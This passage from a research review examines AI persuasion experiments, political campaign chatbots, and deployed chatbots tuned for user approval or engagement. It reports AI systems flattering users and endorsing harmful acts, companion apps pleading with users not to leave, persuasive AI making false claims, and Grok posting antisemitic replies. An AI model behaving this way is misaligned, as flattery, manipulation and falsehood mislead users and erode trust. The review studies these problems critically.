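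Claim density also predicted which groups of persuaders did best. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims statistically accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Listeners were bad at spotting them, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

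This is good evidence that speed and length gave AI an edge, because the researchers varied them deliberately. The evidence about the number of claims is weaker, because the restrictions changed length, speed and claims together, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and there are only thirteen averages to compare. Even if making more claims does persuade people, each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

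Forceful language doesn't explain AI's success. Earlier research attributed a language model's advantage over humans partly to its use of "maximizers," emphatic words such as "completely." In the contest with experts, AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans and still won. Humans who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts.

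The most persuasive style was therefore closer to a well-prepared lawyer's than to a demagogue's, except on accuracy. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, rewarding a system only for changing minds does nothing to discourage false claims. The AI systems again had instructions to inform, so scapegoating and appeals to fear remain untested.

### Conversations about candidates

People may be more open to persuasion about a policy than about a presidential candidate they already oppose. Lin and colleagues tested conversations about candidates in a study in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted with an AI that supported one of them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

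Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that an AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points.

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional ads from recent American elections, but that comparison uses the group that shifted most. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the overall American effect at around 2–3 points. The 2016 ads had an effect of 0.049 points, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, so a chatbot was perhaps twice as persuasive as an ad. The chatbot also had three rounds of messages in which to persuade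 people.

Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect, of more than 10 points, in a Massachusetts experiment about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns can persuade people when there is no party label to follow. Strong party loyalty seems to hinder AI persuasion as it does human campaigning.

Of 27 rhetorical strategies, offering factual information was one of the best predictors of success. The chatbots used emotional appeals and direct calls to vote less often, and these were less persuasive. Conversations about policy worked better than conversations about a candidate's personality. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became much less persuasive. But the researchers had instructed the models to be positive, respectful and factual. A polite chatbot's emotional appeals differ too much from a demagogue's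 for these results to show much about how voters would respond to a chatbot that tried to frighten them.

The chatbots were told to stick to the facts but still made some inaccurate claims. In all three countries, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more of them than those supporting left-leaning ones.

### Getting people to act

Demagogues also need followers who will act for them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI can get people to act as well as agree. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the voting system. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

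In a September 2025 experiment, AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In a second experiment in March 2026, with newer models and different instructions, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants' support for the petitions rose much less, by 0.15 standard deviations in that experiment.

The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Giving facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest gain, even though it was among the best ways to change opinions. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

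One set of instructions resembled a demagogue's methods, telling the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice. Its effect was between those of the fact-based and growing-commitment instructions, so outrage worked, but no better than several calmer techniques. The petitions mostly asked for help or protection for someone, and outrage against an enemy might work differently.

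Across the combinations of models and instructions, the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. With only 15 combinations in the first experiment and eight in the second, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A stronger reason to separate persuasion from mobilization is that opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. The populist call to action described earlier likewise led only existing supporters to sign a petition.

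A demagogue can be dangerous without converting anyone. An AI system rewarded for signatures, donations or turnout could likewise succeed by focusing on people who already agree, and it might learn different tactics from one rewarded for changing minds.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

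The fundraising AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information can move people to act, at least when it concerns the results of the action. But giving away part of a small bonus and signing a petition are both easy. Neither experiment tested whether AI could get people to do anything demanding or dangerous, such as joining a march that might turn violent.

### How long the effects last

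In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their policy experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later.

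More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video each had a 13-point effect, which had fallen to about 5 points after five weeks. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month.

A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is impressive for a single conversation of about 14 minutes, and it is hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers. These experiments can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

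### Which figures can be compared

| Form of persuasion | Participants | Outcome | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, text conversation of about 14 minutes | Online, British policies | Agreement, 0–100 | None | 13–14 points |
| Elite debater, same format | Same | Same | None | 8.3 points |
| Professional canvasser, same format | Same | Same | None | 6.9 points |
| AI, same format | Those who returned | Same | 5–10 months | 1.9 points |
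| All human persuaders, same format | Those who returned | Same | 5–10 months | 0.4 points, not significant |
| AI, short text conversation | Online, US | Share supporting in-state tuition | None; 5 weeks | 13 points; 5 points |
| Teacher's three-minute video | Same | Same | None; 5 weeks | 13 points; 5 points |
| AI, three rounds of messages | Likely US voters who opposed the AI's candidate | Candidate preference, 0–100 | None | 1.5–3.9 points |
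| AI, similar conversations | Canadian and Polish opponents of the AI's candidate | Candidate preference | None | About 10 points |
| Presidential campaign ad | US, nationally representative | Voting intention | None | 0.7 points, not significant |
| Campaign mail, calls and visits | US voters in general elections | Candidate choice | Election day | About zero |
| AI, text conversation of about 7 minutes | Online, UK | Signing a real petition | None | 12.8 and 19.7 points |
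| AI, text conversation of about 10 minutes | Online | Share of £1 bonus donated | None | 21.3 points |
| Professional canvasser, same format | Same | Same | None | 6.6 points |

Comparisons between AI and humans are most reliable when both are tested in the same experiment, with the same audience, the same outcome and the same delay before it is measured. The comparisons in which AI outperformed the debaters and canvassers meet this standard. The one in which it tied with the teacher's video nearly does, although watching a video is a different experience from having a conversation.

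AI's 14 points are a shift in how strongly people agree with a policy, while the ad's 0.7 points are a change in how many people intend to vote for someone. These are different measures, so the 20-to-1 ratio between them doesn't show how persuasive AI is compared with the ad.

Suppose that 100 residents rate their support for a proposed dam at 20 out of 100, and a chatbot moves each of them to 34. All 100 still oppose the dam. If they had started at 45, the same 14-point shift would have moved them all past the midpoint. The effect on a referendum depends on how many people start near the middle. In the contest with experts, 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some participants would probably have changed their answers without any persuasion.

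People who change their minds about a policy may not change their vote. A resident who comes to support the dam may keep voting for a party that opposes it, because he cares more about taxes or has always voted that way. Lin and colleagues' results give a better idea of how AI might affect votes. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said that about one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention, as did one in ten in Canada and Poland. Those figures could matter in a close election, but participants answered right after hearing one side. Human campaigns' early gains tend to vanish by election day, and nobody has measured whether AI's gains do too.

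### Reaching people outside an experiment

All the participants in these AI experiments had agreed to take a survey, usually for money. To find out how many people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey, Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms. One ad offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video ads. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their survey, while the video would keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, whose median guess was 14%. Using the median would cut the video's cost to about $7 per person, far below the chatbot's. These figures also count people who came to support the tuition policy,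 so they don't measure the cost of winning a vote.

Campaigns are trying to get around the problem by starting the conversation themselves. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that sound like a candidate and exchange personalized texts with thousands of voters at once. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in late October 2026 that campaigns were using such tools to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

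People already choose to talk to a popular chatbot, so there is less need to recruit them. Optimizing for engagement could therefore increase a system's political influence even if it made each conversation no more persuasive. Suppose one chatbot shifts opinion by 4 points among the 1% of voters who talk to it, and another shifts opinion by 1 point among 30%. The second has 7.5 times the total effect. A demagogue who draws large crowds has a similar advantage over a better debater with a small audience.

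### Against a leader with a following

No study has tested AI against a politician with devoted followers. In the contest with human experts, the debaters and canvassers were anonymous strangers, so participants had no reason to feel loyal to them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that politicians might do better, and that AI's advantage might not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

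A well-known politician may well be more persuasive than an AI. In the experiments on leaders' cues, a single line stating Trump's or Obama's position moved opinions without any argument. A politician can also announce a new position to millions of people at once and have journalists repeat it for free. But voters often know in advance what a politician will say, and arguments against a leader's position still work on his supporters. An AI that made 37 claims in a private conversation might win some of them over.

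A direct test would randomly assign a politician's supporters to discuss an issue with him, with an AI speaking for itself, or with an AI writing in his name. He would have to argue for something his supporters didn't already believe, or their opinions would have little room to change. He could hold only a few such conversations a day, while the AI writing in his name could hold thousands. If supporters responded to it as they did to him, AI would add to his influence rather than compete with it.

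## What deployed chatbots have done when tuned to please or engage users

Some companies have tuned their chatbots using data on how users rate each reply and how often they come back. This tuning has produced flattery more clearly than any other demagogic tactic. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began restoring an earlier version three days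 later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

OpenAI introduced the thumbs-up reward alongside other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Raters probably liked flattery all along, but its overall advantage (*d* in the selection formula) could have stayed below zero while other rewards penalized it, then risen above zero once users' ratings counted for more.

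Return visits also influenced which version OpenAI released. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. From many candidate updates, OpenAI chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Users preferred one candidate's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results.

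OpenAI trained the model on approval, then used both approval and engagement to choose among the finished versions. This is best-of-*n* selection applied to whole models instead of drafts. Choosing from a handful of versions is weak selection, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the effect could accumulate. The A/B test can't show that people came back because of flattery, since the versions also differed in other ways.

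ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update. When one of them jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Compliments may work in a private conversation but lose their value when people compare screenshots and see that everyone gets similar praise. Restoring the previous version didn't solve the problem either, because it was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic.

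Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing this message, then restored the earlier version of the model.

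OpenAI had already used the approach that led to the update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices scored hardly any better on OpenAI's science and reasoning tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. The number of daily users also rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump." Approval and engagement seem to have increased together.

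### How common flattery is, and whether people prefer it

Chatbots from more than one company flatter users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, endorsed something the user had done or was thinking of doing.

On about 3,000 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, although the community had decided in every case that they were. On statements about harmful acts, such as deception or forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of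 the time.

The Decoder describes a Reddit user who had hung trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable."

The Reddit comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. The human endorsement rate was 0% only because the researchers picked posts that the community had condemned, and some individual readers would surely have sided with the poster. The difference is still very large for general requests for advice, which are a fairer test.

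Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which most people would think they were wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a critical model for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies about half a point higher, trusted it more, and were 0.6 points more likely to say they would use it again.

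A chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to flatter. Shapira and colleagues did find that reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts, but those prompts contained wrong answers to factual questions, whereas a quarrel with a friend has no answer to look up. People may want a chatbot to correct their facts and still want it to take their side. If so, chatbots would probably flatter users more about their political opinions than about dates or capitals.

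The participants said they would return, but the experiments didn't track whether they did. The comparison also lacked a neutral reply, so some of the apparent preference for flattery may be a dislike of criticism.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery changed both groups' judgment of the dispute about equally. Flattery therefore seems to work without a human leader behind it. It worked better on people who considered the source objective, and participants often described the flattering models as "fair" or "honest." Many evidently mistook agreement for an independent opinion.

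These conflicts were personal, but political flattery could arise in the same way. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI has acknowledged that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own politics. Training on such ratings could therefore produce a chatbot that agrees with users on both sides, as the theory suggested, and hardens their opinions.

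### Companion apps that try to keep people talking

Companion apps let users chat with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, and many earn more when people stay longer. One company, Chai Research, described how it optimized for this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model trained on past conversations chose one. The researchers had trained the chatbot, a small model, on novels and other literature, and they didn't retrain it for engagement.

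They tested three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep replying | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

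These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 new users would normally have been active on day 30, about 13 would have been with the best version. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether users stayed for a month, so two measures of engagement can favor different replies. Irvine and colleagues didn't analyze the content of the winning replies, which may have flattered people or just told better stories.

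De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps by chatting briefly, saying goodbye and recording the reply, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or pleading with them not to go. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used such a tactic.

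The five apps' rates ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai, whose developer had published the engagement reward model two years earlier. Chai may have changed its system since, but the low rate is a reason not to assume that optimization produced the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues point to the companies' financial incentives. The chatbots may instead have been imitating fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

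The overall rate also comes from artificial conversations. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells," but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat until the researchers sent a prepared goodbye. The researchers found goodbyes in only 12–23% of real conversations from three other sources, although the share was higher in long ones.

The researchers tested whether the tactics worked by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. It replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

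| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

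All five replies kept people longer, though not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint made them curious, while anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies. Of 250 sampled participants who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A system rewarded for minutes of use could learn any of these tactics. If the reward were for months of use, the hint would be a better tactic, because it kept people longest without making them more likely to quit.

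These tactics are personal rather than political. The plea is the closest to a demagogue's demand for loyalty, but the loyalty is to a companion and doesn't involve serving a cause or blaming anyone.

### Grok's instructions to be engaging

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI said that a software update the night before had mistakenly given Grok some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

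xAI experimented with the instructions and blamed three passages. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are "politically correct." Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. The third included the words "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging." The company concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in the conversation.

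Of these cases, this one links engagement to demagogic content most directly, but xAI hadn't trained Grok on engagement. A prompt changes what a model writes only while it is in place, and it doesn't alter the model itself. The prompt also didn't reward Grok for getting replies. Grok apparently produced what its training had associated with blunt, engaging posts in the style of the people it was answering.

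In the selection formula, a prompt changes a tactic's starting share, π₀, while training on a reward changes how much that share grows. The episode shows that a badly chosen prompt can make extremist posts common enough for later training to amplify, but not that such posts would earn more engagement than others.

xAI's account leaves some of the behavior unexplained. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting, and an instruction to match a post's tone can't easily explain those. A few days earlier, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, who thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. xAI described the faulty update as "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's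 Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That can be true of the update while the model's training still affected how it responded. Giving the same three passages to other companies' models would show how much depended on Grok itself.

### Chatbots that speak for candidates

Grok embarrassed its owner, but a candidate may lose votes over what a campaign chatbot says. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in December that Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress, was using an AI caller named Ashley, which had made thousands of calls to Pennsylvania voters. By the 2026 midterms, AI texting was more common than AI calling, and even a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" had adopted it, according to CBS News.

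Most people ignore campaign texts from AI chatbots. A partner at Vector Political, an AI texting firm, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor hired the company Convos to text more than 1 million voters. This led to over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, or about one for every 100 voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Taylor won easily, but there was no control group to show whether the texts helped.

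The vendors describe fairly sober systems. Convos trained its chatbot on Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and details of the election. According to CMOtech US, a product called IONCandidate answers in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive exchanges to human staff. A competitor quoted by NPR warned that users can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things," which gives campaigns a strong reason to keep them dull.

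Still, the vendors have the data needed to optimize for engagement. The Vector Political partner said some people talk to its chatbot for hours. IONCandidate adds each exchange to an individual voter file, and campaigns can use these files to divide voters into groups. None of these reports describes a campaign training its chatbot on this data. For now, the feedback seems to go to human strategists, who can use voters' complaints to improve policies or find more effective scapegoats.

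North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a machine. One vendor says some people talk longer when they know this, but he calls the evidence anecdotal (*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Campaigns & Elections). In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, knowing that a reply came from AI didn't protect people from flattery, so disclosure may do little to reduce a flattering campaign chatbot's influence.

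Campaigns also want ordinary chatbots to repeat their positions, so they are replacing brief policy blurbs on their websites with much more detailed ones, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). Here, campaigns that optimize for AI systems have a reason to provide detail rather than slogans.

### What developers say about engagement and politics

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement." Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman asked employees for "better use of user signals," partly to reach the top of LM Arena, according to the report that Low reproduces. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it had adjusted its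 training to keep user feedback from counting too much.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to delay launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when users in A/B tests liked the model. It had no such test in April 2025, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less flattering. Some users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose some customers.

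OpenAI's written rules didn't prevent the sycophantic update. The company publishes a Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for how models should behave. Fortune points out that when the update came out, the Spec already said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time." OpenAI published a revised version in October 2025, but such rules affect a model only if the training rewards and tests enforce them.

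Some safeguards on political content have an effect. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model to win elections, and several models refused Jose and colleagues' requests for propaganda. In October 2025, OpenAI described work to make ChatGPT less likely to adopt a user's political opinions or talk like a committed partisan. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people saw less political slant in models instructed to be neutral. But a neutral model can still persuade people. OpenAI's account of its release process in May 2025 lists tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but doesn't mention political persuasion.

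It is hard to tell from incidents how often any of this happens, because reporters hear about the most shocking conversations and only the company can see the rest. Using a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened their condition, but a behavior that affects fewer than one user in a thousand can still involve a very large number of people. No developer seems to have published a similar count of how often its chatbot blames an out-group, stirs up political fear or tells users that their side is right.
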